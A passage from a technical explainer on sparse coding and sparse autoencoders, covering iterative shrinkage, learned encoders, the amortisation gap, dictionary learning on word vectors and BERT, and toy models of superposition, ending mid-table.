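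The convolutional network also lets higher layers influence lower ones, so the probability that a first-layer unit is active depends on both the image and the active units above it. The layers therefore have to update each other repeatedly, and five rounds were enough in most experiments. A single upward pass often works well when an image contains no occlusions or ambiguities, but it does not let higher layers help interpret unclear details in lower ones.

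## Replacing the iterative search with a trained encoder

The sparse deep belief net computes its hidden units in one pass, but it loses explaining away, so units with overlapping weights all respond to the same edge. In Olshausen and Field's model, units compete to explain the image, but finding the coefficients requires a separate search for every image. From 2006 onwards, several groups tried to get sparse codes at the speed of a single pass by training a network, called an encoder, to predict the coefficients. This is known as amortised inference. Training takes a lot of computation, but encoding each new input afterwards takes very little. The sparse autoencoders that researchers now fit to language models work this way.

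### One step of the search

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, write the cost of a code z for an input x as

E = ½|x − Dz|² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where D is a matrix whose columns are the dictionary elements, each of length 1. Apart from the factor of ½, this is the 1996 cost with the absolute-value penalty. Iterative shrinkage-thresholding, or ISTA, lowers it by repeating one step:

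z ← h(z + (1/L) Dᵀ(x − Dz))

As in the 1996 model, each unit filters the remainder x − Dz, the part of the input that the code has not yet reconstructed. The constant L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD to keep the steps from overshooting. The function h then moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/L, and sets any coefficient already within λ/L of zero to exactly zero.

Take a dictionary with the elements (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), an input equal to the third element, and λ = 0.1. The smallest L allowed is 2. Starting from zero, the coefficients develop like this:

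| Steps | Element (1, 0) | Element (0, 1) | Element (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 46 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Converged | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

After one step, the three elements together reconstruct most of the input. The remainder is small, so each further step changes little, and the third element takes 46 steps to replace the other two.

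The alternative that takes the least computation is to multiply the input by each element once and subtract a threshold of 0.1. This gives coefficients of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The third is right, but the other two should be zero, and both components of the reconstruction, (1.04, 1.42), are more than 70 per cent too large. The objective E is 0.499, compared with 0.095 for the converged code.

Adding momentum makes ISTA faster, but an accurate code still takes several dozen steps, according to Gregor and LeCun. Coordinate descent, which changes one well-chosen coefficient at a time, was widely considered the fastest method in 2010. But applications have to repeat the search many times. The object-recognition system in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, 2008) needed a code at each of 128 × 128 positions, or 16,384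 codes for one small image. Learning a dictionary also requires a new search for each training example.

### Encoders trained together with the dictionary

*Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, 2006) combined a linear encoder with a linear decoder, and put a nonlinearity before the decoder to make the code sparse and nearly binary. For each training patch, the algorithm searches for a code that reconstructs the patch well and stays close to the encoder's output. It then adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce both errors. The method learned pen strokes from handwritten digits and Gabor-like filters from natural images.

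Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote a similar compromise as one cost:

|x − Dz|² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ| + α |z − F(x)|², with F(x) = G tanh(Wx + b)

F is the encoder, with filters W, biases b and one gain per unit in G. With α = 0, the encoder has no influence on the search, and the method is close to Olshausen and Field's. As α grows without limit, z has to equal F(x), and the method becomes a sparse autoencoder with no search. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used α = 1. They report, without figures, that the autoencoder limit worked well when the code had about as many coefficients as the input had dimensions, but that a finite α gave better results for highly overcomplete dictionaries. Interpretability researchers later settled on the autoencoder limit with highly overcomplete dictionaries, the combination that did worse in these tests.

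The encoder was more than 100 times faster than an exact solver, but not very accurate. On 20,000 image patches, its codes had a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.1 decibels relative to the exact ones, so the error had about half the variance of the exact codes. An encoder of the same form, trained afterwards on the exact codes alone, reached only 3.2 decibels. Joint training was therefore not the problem, and the more likely cause was the limited computation a single layer can perform.

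These rough codes still worked well for recognition. On Caltech 101, a set of object photographs, a classifier was more accurate with them than with the exact codes, reaching 53 per cent. On handwritten digits, the method had the highest reconstruction error of those compared but the best classification accuracy. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also applied both kinds of code to a video, and the exact coefficients switched between positive, zero and negative from one frame to the next more often than the encoder's. When two dictionary elements overlap, a slight change in the image can make the search switch from one to the other, whereas the output of a smooth encoder changes gradually.

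### A search with trained steps

Gregor and LeCun, who wanted accurate codes, identified two faults in this encoder. The tanh function is steep around zero, which makes it hard for the encoder to produce values close to zero. The encoder also has no competition between units.

Their solution starts from the ISTA step, which they rearranged as

z ← h(Wₑx + Sz), with Wₑ = (1/L)Dᵀ and S = I − (1/L)DᵀD

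The matrix S contains the inhibition between units. Learned ISTA (LISTA) runs a small fixed number of these steps, but learns Wₑ, S and the thresholds instead of calculating them from the dictionary. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and exact codes that a conventional solver computed in advance.

The example with three elements shows why trained steps can be much faster. The one-pass code is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the third unit inhibits the first by 0.6 times its own value and the second by 0.8 times, and neither of them inhibits the third, the inputs to the first two units fall to 0.06 and 0.08. Both are below the threshold of 0.1, and the third unit stays at 0.9, so one round of feedback produces the converged answer.

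The same weights fail on the input (1, 0). The first unit should settle at 0.9 with the others at zero, but the third unit starts at 0.5, cuts the first to 0.6, and stays on because nothing inhibits it. Trained steps are fast because they are specialised to the training distribution. Gregor and LeCun sought good codes only for inputs from that distribution, and they warn that running the network for extra steps may not bring it closer to the exact code. Within those limits, their trained version of coordinate descent reached the same error as the original with a tenth of the computation.

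*Understanding Trainable Sparse Coding via Matrix Factorization* (2016) attributes the gain to structure that the problems share because they all use one dictionary. It also found that sharing weights across all steps, as LISTA does, is less effective than learning separate weights for each step. Another drawback is that training on exact codes requires a known dictionary. *Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (2020) describes training the unrolled network as an autoencoder instead, which needs no codes in advance.

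### Autoencoders without a search

Other researchers dropped the search altogether. Andrew Ng's Stanford lecture notes *Sparse autoencoder* (2011) describe a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input under a penalty on average activity:

β Σⱼ [ρ log(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))]

Here ρ̂ⱼ is hidden unit j's average activation over the training set, ρ is a target such as 0.05, and β is the weight of the penalty. With ρ = 0.05, the bracket is zero when a unit's average equals the target, 0.09 when it is 0.2, and 0.49 when it is 0.5. A set of 100 such units trained on 10 by 10 patches of natural images learned edges. This penalty, like the one in the sparse deep belief net, acts on lifetime sparseness, not population sparseness.

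Quoc Le, Ng and colleagues built a far larger network of this general type in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012). It had about a billion connections and trained on 10 million frames of YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. Its sparseness penalty applied to pooled groups of filters rather than to single coefficients. Without labels in training, one unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7 per cent accuracy. Always answering "not a face" would have scored 64.8 per cent. The researchers picked this unit as the best of many, so a fairer comparison is with the best of 100,000 linear filters taken from the training images, which reached 74 per cent.

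In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey replaced the penalty with a limit of k active units per input. The network multiplies the input by its weights, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage that comes from penalising large coefficients. In the three-element example with k = 1, the network keeps only the third element, with a coefficient of exactly 1.

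Choosing the k largest matches in one pass is safe if the elements overlap little enough. Suppose k elements are active, with coefficients between z_min and z_max, and no two elements in the dictionary overlap by more than μ. An active element's match with the input is then at least z_min − (k − 1)μz_max, and an inactive element's match is at most kμz_max. One pass therefore finds the right elements whenever

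(2k − 1)μ < z_min/z_max

Makhzani and Frey gave a guarantee of this kind. For ten equally strong elements, it requires μ to be below 1/19, or about 0.05. This bound covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up. In practice, many of them cancel.

*The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (2011), by Adam Coates and Ng, examined how much the encoder matters compared with the dictionary. They learned dictionaries with several algorithms, computed codes from each dictionary in several ways, and measured how well a classifier did with every combination. Dictionaries made by a fast clustering method, or by picking image patches at random, worked about as well as those learned by sparse coding. The method used to compute the codes mattered more. Full sparse coding did particularly well when there were few labelled examples, while a plain threshold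 on the filter outputs was often competitive when there were many.

This result was useful for object recognition because it meant training required little computation. But if random patches support a classifier as well as learned elements do, good performance on a task is weak evidence that the elements are the right ones, which matters to anyone who wants to interpret the dictionary.

### What weights and biases can repair

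The one-pass code of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 came from an encoder with tied weights, meaning it uses the dictionary elements as its filters. The same example shows how much training can improve the encoder.

Raising the thresholds of the first two units to 0.6 and 0.8 silences them for this input. But a bias subtracts a constant, while the unwanted response grows with the coefficient that causes it. If the input is twice as strong, the units' matches double to 1.2 and 1.6 and they turn on again. The first unit would also miss its own element whenever that element appeared at a strength below 0.6.

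Separate encoder weights work better for the first two units. With the weights (1, −0.75), the first unit still gets 1 from its own element, exactly 0 from the third at any strength, and a negative value from the second. A rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes that negative value. The weights (−1.33, 1) do the same for the second unit.

Without a bias, no weights can make the third unit respond above zero to its own element while staying at or below zero for the other two. Its element equals 0.6 times the first element plus 0.8 times the second, so its response to that element is 0.6 times its response to the first plus 0.8 times its response to the second. If both of those responses are at or below zero, their weighted sum is too.

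A bias can correct this, but only if the coefficients are fixed. With weights of (2.5, 2.5) and a bias of −2.5, the third unit gives 1 for its own element and 0 for each of the others when every coefficient is 1. If its own element arrives at half strength, the unit does not respond. If the first element arrives at double strength, the unit gives 2.5 even though its own element is absent. A trained bias is therefore useful when interference is small compared with the coefficients, as it may be in a high-dimensional layer with little overlap, but it cannot replace competition when two elements overlap strongly and their coefficients vary.

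### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved this limitation formally in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes an encoder produces and the best codes available. Their theorem concerns sparse codes with N coefficients, of which at most K are nonzero, where K is at least 2. A linear map compresses each code into a vector of M numbers, with K log(N/K) ≤ M < N. The map must also satisfy the restricted isometry property, which roughly means that it preserves the lengths of sparse vectors and so keeps different sparse codes apart. Under these conditions the original code can in principle be recovered, up to sign, but the theorem shows that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a rectifier cannot recover every such code.

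The proof begins with the N codes that have a single active coefficient. For each of them, the encoder's linear part has to give the active unit its correct value and every other unit zero or less. Since K is at least 2, codes with two active coefficients are also valid, and the linear part's output for such a code is the sum of its outputs for the two coefficients separately. If element B alone gives unit A −0.3, the rectifier sets that to zero, but when A and B are both active, A's coefficient comes out 0.3 too low. So every unwanted response has to be exactly zero. N units that each respond only to their own element would need N independent directions, but the compressed vector has only M.

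The weights (1, −0.75) from the earlier example have this problem. They work when only one element is present, but if the first two elements are both present at a strength of 1, the first unit outputs 0.25 instead of 1.

The argument about sums also applies to an autoencoder that keeps the k largest values, which may choose the right elements and still get their coefficients wrong. With tied weights and k = 2, if the input is the sum of the example's first and third elements, each at a strength of 1, the network gives both a coefficient of 1.6, because each element's match with the input includes its overlap with the other element.

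The theorem is a worst-case result about exact recovery of all K-sparse codes in one pass. O'Neill and colleagues state that it does not contradict earlier proofs that a one-layer encoder recovers most codes from a random distribution, and that it does not apply to encoders with several layers or steps. The theorem does not quantify the gap, which depends on the data.

They measured it first on artificial data with 16 coefficients, three of them active, compressed into eight numbers. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true coefficients and the recovered ones. With the true codes available for training, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 coefficients, 20 of them active, compressed into 200 numbers. When the methods had to learn the dictionary too, iterative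 sparse coding scored higher than the one-layer encoder by more than 10 per cent on the coefficients and about 10 per cent on the dictionary. The advantage was smaller when some elements were much more common than others, which is probably closer to what happens in a language model.

These data favour the search in one respect, because half of the true coefficients, drawn from a normal distribution, were negative, and a unit that ends in a rectifier cannot represent a negative coefficient. Adding biases to the encoder made no significant difference, whereas Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had found biases "quite important" in toy models. With three of 16 elements active in eight dimensions, the overlaps are large, so a bias would not be expected to help much.

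In the test closest to practical use, O'Neill and colleagues trained three systems on activations from one 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each system had a dictionary of 16,896 elements. To score an element, they had one copy of GPT-4o write an explanation of it from the text that activated it most strongly, and another copy use the explanation to predict which other examples would activate it. They graded these predictions by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

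| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Active elements per input | Dictionary elements never used | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer added | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative search, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer did better on error, sparseness and F1, though it left more of its dictionary unused. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that simple encoders are not necessary for interpretable results. But the table does not show that a smaller amortisation gap makes elements easier to interpret. The iterative search should have the smallest gap, yet its elements scored no better than those of the one-layer encoder. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained the iterative search poorly, and say the hidden-layer encoder's advantage still needs explaining.

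The search also takes a lot of computation at this size. Each step multiplies by the dictionary twice, using about 13 million multiplications each time, so 100 steps take about 2.6 billion per input, 200 times as many as the one-layer encoder.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adopts this concept, treating a sparse autoencoder as an amortised approximation to sparse coding. It defines the gap for each input and averages it over a dataset. Measured by the cost E, the gap is 0.404 for the tied encoder in the three-element example. The average gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough, so a measured gap can come from poor training as well as from the architecture.

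### Matching pursuit as an encoder

One way to reduce the gap is to put a short search back into the autoencoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993. At each step, matching pursuit finds the dictionary element that best matches the remainder of the input, uses the strength of that match as the coefficient, and subtracts the element's contribution. T steps give a code with at most T active elements. Training adjusts the dictionary through all of these steps, with no separate encoder weights.

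In the three-element example, the first step picks the third element with a coefficient of 1. Subtracting it leaves nothing for the other two to explain, which is how matching pursuit achieves explaining away. But matching pursuit is greedy, meaning it never revises a choice. For the input (1, 1), it starts with the third element because that has the largest match, 1.4. Its second step adds 0.16 of the first element, and the reconstruction is still off by 0.12, although the first two elements add up to the input exactly.

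Costa and colleagues compared this encoder with four one-pass autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 dictionary elements, it reconstructed the images better than the others at every level of sparseness they tried, with half as many parameters. With ten active elements per image, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the others levelled off. Elements with large coefficients looked like whole digits and tended to come early in the sequence, and later steps added stroke details.

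The elements of the matching-pursuit dictionary also overlapped more overall than those of the one-pass autoencoders, but its elements that were used together for one image overlapped less. This fits the inequality for one-pass selection. An encoder that chooses all its elements at once does better with a dictionary whose elements are nearly at right angles, so training pushes the dictionary in that direction, whether or not the underlying properties of the data are.

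A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested whether this distorts the result. It used artificial data with 20 known directions arranged as a tree, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Two standard autoencoders tended to merge child directions with their parents. A third design, built to learn hierarchies, kept the levels apart but created spurious negative correlations between siblings. The matching-pursuit version recovered both kinds of structure but deteriorated when siblings overlapped too much.

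On activations from four vision models, with 25 times as many dictionary elements as dimensions, the matching-pursuit autoencoder also explained more variance than the others with the same number of active elements. Its reconstructions kept improving when it ran for more steps than in training, whereas those of an autoencoder that keeps the k largest values could get worse. Neither result is surprising, since each step of matching pursuit picks the element that reduces the error most and can never increase it. The results are evidence that the code is efficient, but not that the dictionary is correct. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the design as a tool for studying hierarchical structure, not as a generally better autoencoder, and warns that its assumptions may not suit other kinds of data.

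### The argument for a weak encoder

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of a small language model. They considered iterative methods but decided against them, partly because they wanted to train on 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that such methods might be "too strong", because they could recover features from the activations "which the model itself cannot access". A sparse autoencoder's encoder is similar to a layer of the language model, so they expected it to be about as good at recovering features as the model is.

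They offer this as a concern, not a finding. They also say that standard dictionary learning had shown significant problems with overfitting, but their argument about access does not depend on that. The concern is reasonable because a powerful enough search could find a sparse description of a vector even if no later part of the network used the components in that description.

Their supporting argument from computational complexity is weaker. They note that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard and that the network certainly isn't doing it. Exact compressed sensing means recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, and no known algorithm does this efficiently in every case. But practical methods don't do it either. ISTA solves an easier problem with the absolute-value penalty, and matching pursuit takes a fixed number of greedy steps. A deep network with many layers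 remaining could carry out a few such steps. O'Neill and colleagues make the related objection that a one-layer encoder is too restrictive for activations produced by many rounds of computation.

The comparison fails in the other direction for the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. That model had a single layer, and its activations went through one more linear map before the output. Even the "weak" encoder did something that the rest of the model did not, because it applied a threshold to those activations and no later layer did.

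The three-element example suggests that the disagreement is about whether a code should describe what later neurons can read from the activation vector or what the vector contains. When only the third element is present, a later neuron that reads the vector along the direction (1, 0) still receives 0.6. A one-pass code that includes the first element, produced by an encoder that matches the network's own abilities, is therefore a fair description of what that neuron can read. The converged code from an iterative search includes only the third element and is the most economical description of what the vector contains. Researchers who want to know which properties the network represents usually want the content, but only if the network uses it.

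The higher F1 scores for GPT-2 do not settle this, because they measure whether a language model can predict when an element is active, and an element could be perfectly predictable without affecting the network's behaviour. The vision results leave the same doubt. *From Flat to Hierarchical* counts it as an advantage that matching pursuit can reach features that no single linear map can extract, but those are the features Bricken and colleagues were worried about.

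Restricting the encoder is an indirect safeguard, because a one-pass autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations whether or not later layers use what it reconstructs. Bricken and colleagues point out that training ignores an element's effect on the model's output, so that effect can be used afterwards to check the element's interpretation. The same check works for a dictionary from a stronger method. Researchers can change one coefficient, pass the altered activation vector through the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts.

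## Dictionaries learned from word vectors and transformer activations

The dictionaries of the 1990s described images, and each element was a small picture that researchers could recognise as an edge. In the 2010s, researchers began to fit dictionaries to lists of numbers produced by a trained system. Each element of such a dictionary is also a list of numbers, so researchers have to study the inputs that use it to find out whether it stands for anything.

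### Word senses as sparse sums

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute these vectors from large collections of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Arithmetic on the vectors can capture some relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

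The individual numbers in these vectors usually have no meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Multiplying all the vectors by an invertible matrix, and the weights applied to them by its inverse, leaves the system's behavior unchanged. No set of axes is special, so researchers have to look for meaningful directions in some other way.

A word with several senses gets only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that this vector is a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have. In their model of text, the topic is a vector that drifts slowly, and words whose vectors lie close to it are more likely to appear. They proved that in this model a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of its contexts. The average over all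 contexts is a weighted average of the averages for each sense. If "tie" meant clothing in 3,000 places and a drawn match in 1,000, its vector would be about 0.75 times the clothing vector plus 0.25 times the match vector.

To test this, they picked random pairs of words. For each pair, they replaced every occurrence of either word with the same made-up word and trained a vector for it. Since the two "senses" of the made-up word are known, the theory predicts its vector. With ten pairs, the cosine between the predicted and trained GloVe vectors averaged 0.91, where 1 would mean the same direction. It was still 0.77 after they replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary.

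In the image model, the edges in the sum are all present at once, but a writer who uses "tie" usually means only one of the senses summed in its vector. The coefficients of a word vector therefore describe how people use the word across a whole collection of text, not which sense it has in any one sentence.

The vector for "tie" alone does not reveal its senses, because infinitely many sums produce it. Arora and colleagues therefore made all the words share one dictionary. They looked for about 2,000 elements such that a sum of at most five approximates each word's 300-dimensional vector, and they note that this is simply sparse coding as in Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper. The five elements for "tie" lie close to these words:

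- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The opera element is a mistake, which Arora and colleagues say is common for the last one or two elements assigned to a word. Allowing more elements per word made this worse. The squares of a word's coefficients add up to at most roughly the squared length of its vector, so additional coefficients have to be small and are hard to tell from noise. The researchers discarded about 100 elements that had no clear meaning.

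They also tested the method on 200 words with 704 dictionary senses, describing each sense by eight related words. The program was given a word and 20 senses, some belonging to other words, and had to pick out the right ones. When it chose four, 65 per cent of its choices were correct and it found 75 per cent of the true senses. Random choices would be correct about 18 per cent of the time. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well as the program. Because the dictionary's 2,000 elements are too few to separate all the senses in a language, the program also used the original word vector, so the score does not measure the dictionary alone.

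Olshausen co-wrote *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which describes a dictionary of 1,000 elements learned from 300-dimensional word vectors. The loss function is the one Gregor and LeCun had used, half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients, except that coefficients cannot be negative. No element may be longer than 1, which prevents the unlimited growth that Olshausen and Field had controlled by adjusting the lengths of their basis functions. The algorithm finds each code with FISTA, a version of iterative shrinkage-thresholding with momentum, so a larger coefficient on one element can still reduce the coefficients of similar elements.

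Zhang and colleagues named each element after the words with the largest coefficients on it. They described "apple" as a mixture of technology, fruit, dessert and living organism. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) reproduced this example in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, where the four named elements made up only 58 per cent of the total and the remaining 42 per cent was labelled "other".

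Some coefficients reflected the training data or the way the vectors were built. "King" had a large coefficient on an element for bedding when the vectors were trained on a crawl of the web, where people shop for king-size beds, but not when they were trained on Wikipedia. In fastText, which builds vectors from fragments of words, "sing" had an unusually large coefficient on the element for the present tense because it contains the letters "ing".

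The elements can also be used to edit word vectors. Adding four times the "female" element to "king" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen", and adding four times the "vehicle" element to "hospital" gives "ambulance". These are selected examples, so they do not show how often such edits succeed.

A broader measure is a standard test with questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Ordinary vector arithmetic with GloVe gave the correct answer to 72.7 per cent of them. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 78.0 per cent by also requiring the answer to have a larger coefficient on the relevant group of elements than the words on the other side of the relation. For example, "queen" should have a larger coefficient on the "female" group than "man" and "king" do. The gain shows that the elements carry usable information, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the extra rule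 uses the other words in the test category and plain arithmetic does not.

Just under 10 per cent of the elements could not be identified. Some of these grouped words by frequency, regardless of meaning, possibly because the algorithm had sampled words in proportion to how often they occurred.

### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

A word vector is the same in every sentence. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer gives every word a new vector that depends on the surrounding text. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to these vectors in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Two of the four authors had helped develop sparse coding. Olshausen co-authored the 1996 model, and Yann LeCun worked on the trained encoders of 2008 and 2010.

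Yun and colleagues studied a version of BERT with 12 layers and 768 numbers per word at each layer. Each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so the vector at any layer is roughly a running total of the earlier layers' contributions. They therefore expected elements from lower layers to remain present in higher ones, and learned a single overcomplete dictionary for all the layers.

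They minimized the same objective as for word vectors, with λ = 0.27, chosen after trying values from 0.03 to 3. When updating the dictionary, they gave less weight to common words so that "the" and "a" would not dominate it. They trained it on 200,000 batches of 200 vectors, 40 million in total, and ran up to 1,000 iterations of FISTA on each batch. Training took about two days on one graphics card.

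To interpret an element, they read the 1,000 words in context with the largest coefficients on it at each layer. They called the average of these coefficients the element's importance at that layer, and plotted it from the first layer to the last. The curves were smooth, and their peaks showed where in the network an element mattered most. The same curves for individual numbers in BERT's activation vectors had no clear pattern.

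Elements that peak early mostly distinguish between senses of a word. One of them identifies "left" as the past tense of "leave". At the input, its average coefficient was the same for the verb as for other uses of "left". The averages differed by layer 2, and at layer 4 the coefficient alone nearly separated the two groups. On a corpus with hand-labelled parts of speech, a classifier using only this coefficient scored 96.5 for recognising the verb, on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

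This shows how much information a single coefficient can hold, but the comparison favors the dictionary. The researchers chose the element because it responded to "left" and fitted the classifier to that word, while the other system labels every word in the language. A comparison with a classifier trained on all 768 numbers at layer 4 would have shown more directly whether the dictionary made the distinction easier to read.

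Elements that peak after about layer 6 respond to patterns in phrases and sentences. One responds to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as inches and then centimetres. Of the 200 words in context with the largest coefficients for this element, none fitted this description at layer 6, 64.5 per cent did at layer 8, and 95.5 per cent did at layer 10. Other elements respond to longer stretches of text, such as the start of a biography or a passage that repeats a phrase.

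To find which words in a passage mattered for these longer patterns, Yun and colleagues replaced random words with a marker for an unknown word, computed the coefficient each time, and fitted a linear regression that gave every word a weight. In the biography example, the name, date of birth, family relations and career all had large weights.

They also checked an interpretation by editing text. They had described one element as responding to several adjectives in a row, and its strongest examples included a review that praised an album with a string of adjectives. They changed the review and measured the coefficient again:

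| Change to the sentence | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives replaced by an unknown-word marker | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence with a quotation mark | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues took these results as confirmation, but the results only partly fit the description. The sentence with neutral adjectives still has several in a row, yet its coefficient is lower than that of the sentence with three adjectives removed. The element seems to respond to the language of reviews as well as to consecutive adjectives. Reading only the strongest examples would not reveal this, because they have both properties.

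The edits also change the text rather than the coefficient, so they show what makes an element active but not whether BERT uses it.

### A reason to expect sparse sums

Dictionary learning produces a sparse description of almost any data, so we need an independent reason to think that a network's activations really are sparse sums. Arora's theory of averaged contexts supplied one for word vectors. The most influential argument for hidden layers came from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

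They built a network whose task is to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and recover them. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h has fewer numbers than x, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², with a weight Iᵢ for how important each feature is.

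A network with two dimensions for five features of different importance stored more of them when they were absent more often. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

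The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why. The network can store the first feature and always output the average value of the second. It can also store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only x₁ is present, h is positive, the first output is correct, and ReLU sets the negative value at the second output to zero. Errors occur only when both features are present, because they partly cancel. For equally important features, each present with probability p = 1 − S, the expected error is p/3 − p²/4 if the network stores only one and p²/3 if they share the dimension without a bias.

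| Probability that a feature is present | Error if one is dropped | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better once p falls below 4/7, or 57 per cent, and its advantage then grows quickly because rare features seldom occur together. The ReLU nonlinearity is essential, because without it each feature would disturb the other's output whenever it was present. Elhage and colleagues show that a linear version never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

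In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also adds 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours. ReLU does not remove these positive values. A negative bias can, but it also makes the correct output smaller. The one-pass encoder of a sparse autoencoder has the same trade-off.

The experiment showed that training can produce superposition, and under what conditions. It did not show that language models meet those conditions, because the researchers built independent, rarely present features into the data. They justified this assumption by noting that most places in an image contain no horizontal edge and most words do not refer to any particular person, and they cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper on images. The toy network is also trained to reproduce its features, while a language model is trained to predict text and may not need to recover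 every property it could represent. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Treating activations as sparse sums requires a way to find the terms. Yun's explicit search was slow for the billions of vectors that a language model can produce, so in 2023 researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, a study that began as an undergraduate project, uses the basic form. The input x is an activation vector of 768 numbers, from which Sharma first subtracts the average over the training data. The encoder turns x into 8,192 coefficients, and the decoder turns these back into 768 numbers:

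z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is a filter that measures how well the input matches one pattern, and the bias sets how good the match has to be before the coefficient rises above zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary elements. Both matrices have about 6.3 million weights, and training adjusts them together to minimise

mean squared error of x̂ + λ × mean of |z|

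Sharma's λ of 0.01 cannot be compared directly with Yun's 0.27, because Sharma averages the error over 768 numbers and the penalty over 8,192, while Yun adds both up. If Sharma also used sums, the equivalent λ would be about 0.0009, and even this depends on how large the activations are. Researchers therefore usually compare dictionaries by reconstruction error and the average number of active coefficients.

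As in the 1996 model, the penalty would make the elements grow indefinitely unless their length was constrained, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every element at 1.

A second problem, dead elements, is new to autoencoders. An element is dead if its encoder filter and bias give a negative result for every training input. ReLU then always outputs zero and has a slope of zero, so training cannot adjust the filter. The element in the decoder does not change either, because its coefficient is always zero. A search avoids this problem because it computes each coefficient from the element itself and the unexplained part of the input. In O'Neill and colleagues' test on GPT-2, it left no element unused. Bricken and colleagues periodically restarted dead elements, pointing them at inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

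The penalty on |z| also makes coefficients too small. If a single element of length 1 should have coefficient c, (c − z)² + λz is smallest at z = c − λ/2, so some reconstruction error always remains. Two later designs avoid this. TopK, adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024), keeps only the k largest coefficients, like the k-sparse autoencoder of 2013. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024), gives each element a learned threshold and leaves every value above it unchanged.

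The difference is easy to see with three elements whose filters match an input with strengths 0.05, 0.3 and 1:

| Match with the input | ReLU, bias −0.2 | TopK, k = 1 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.2 |
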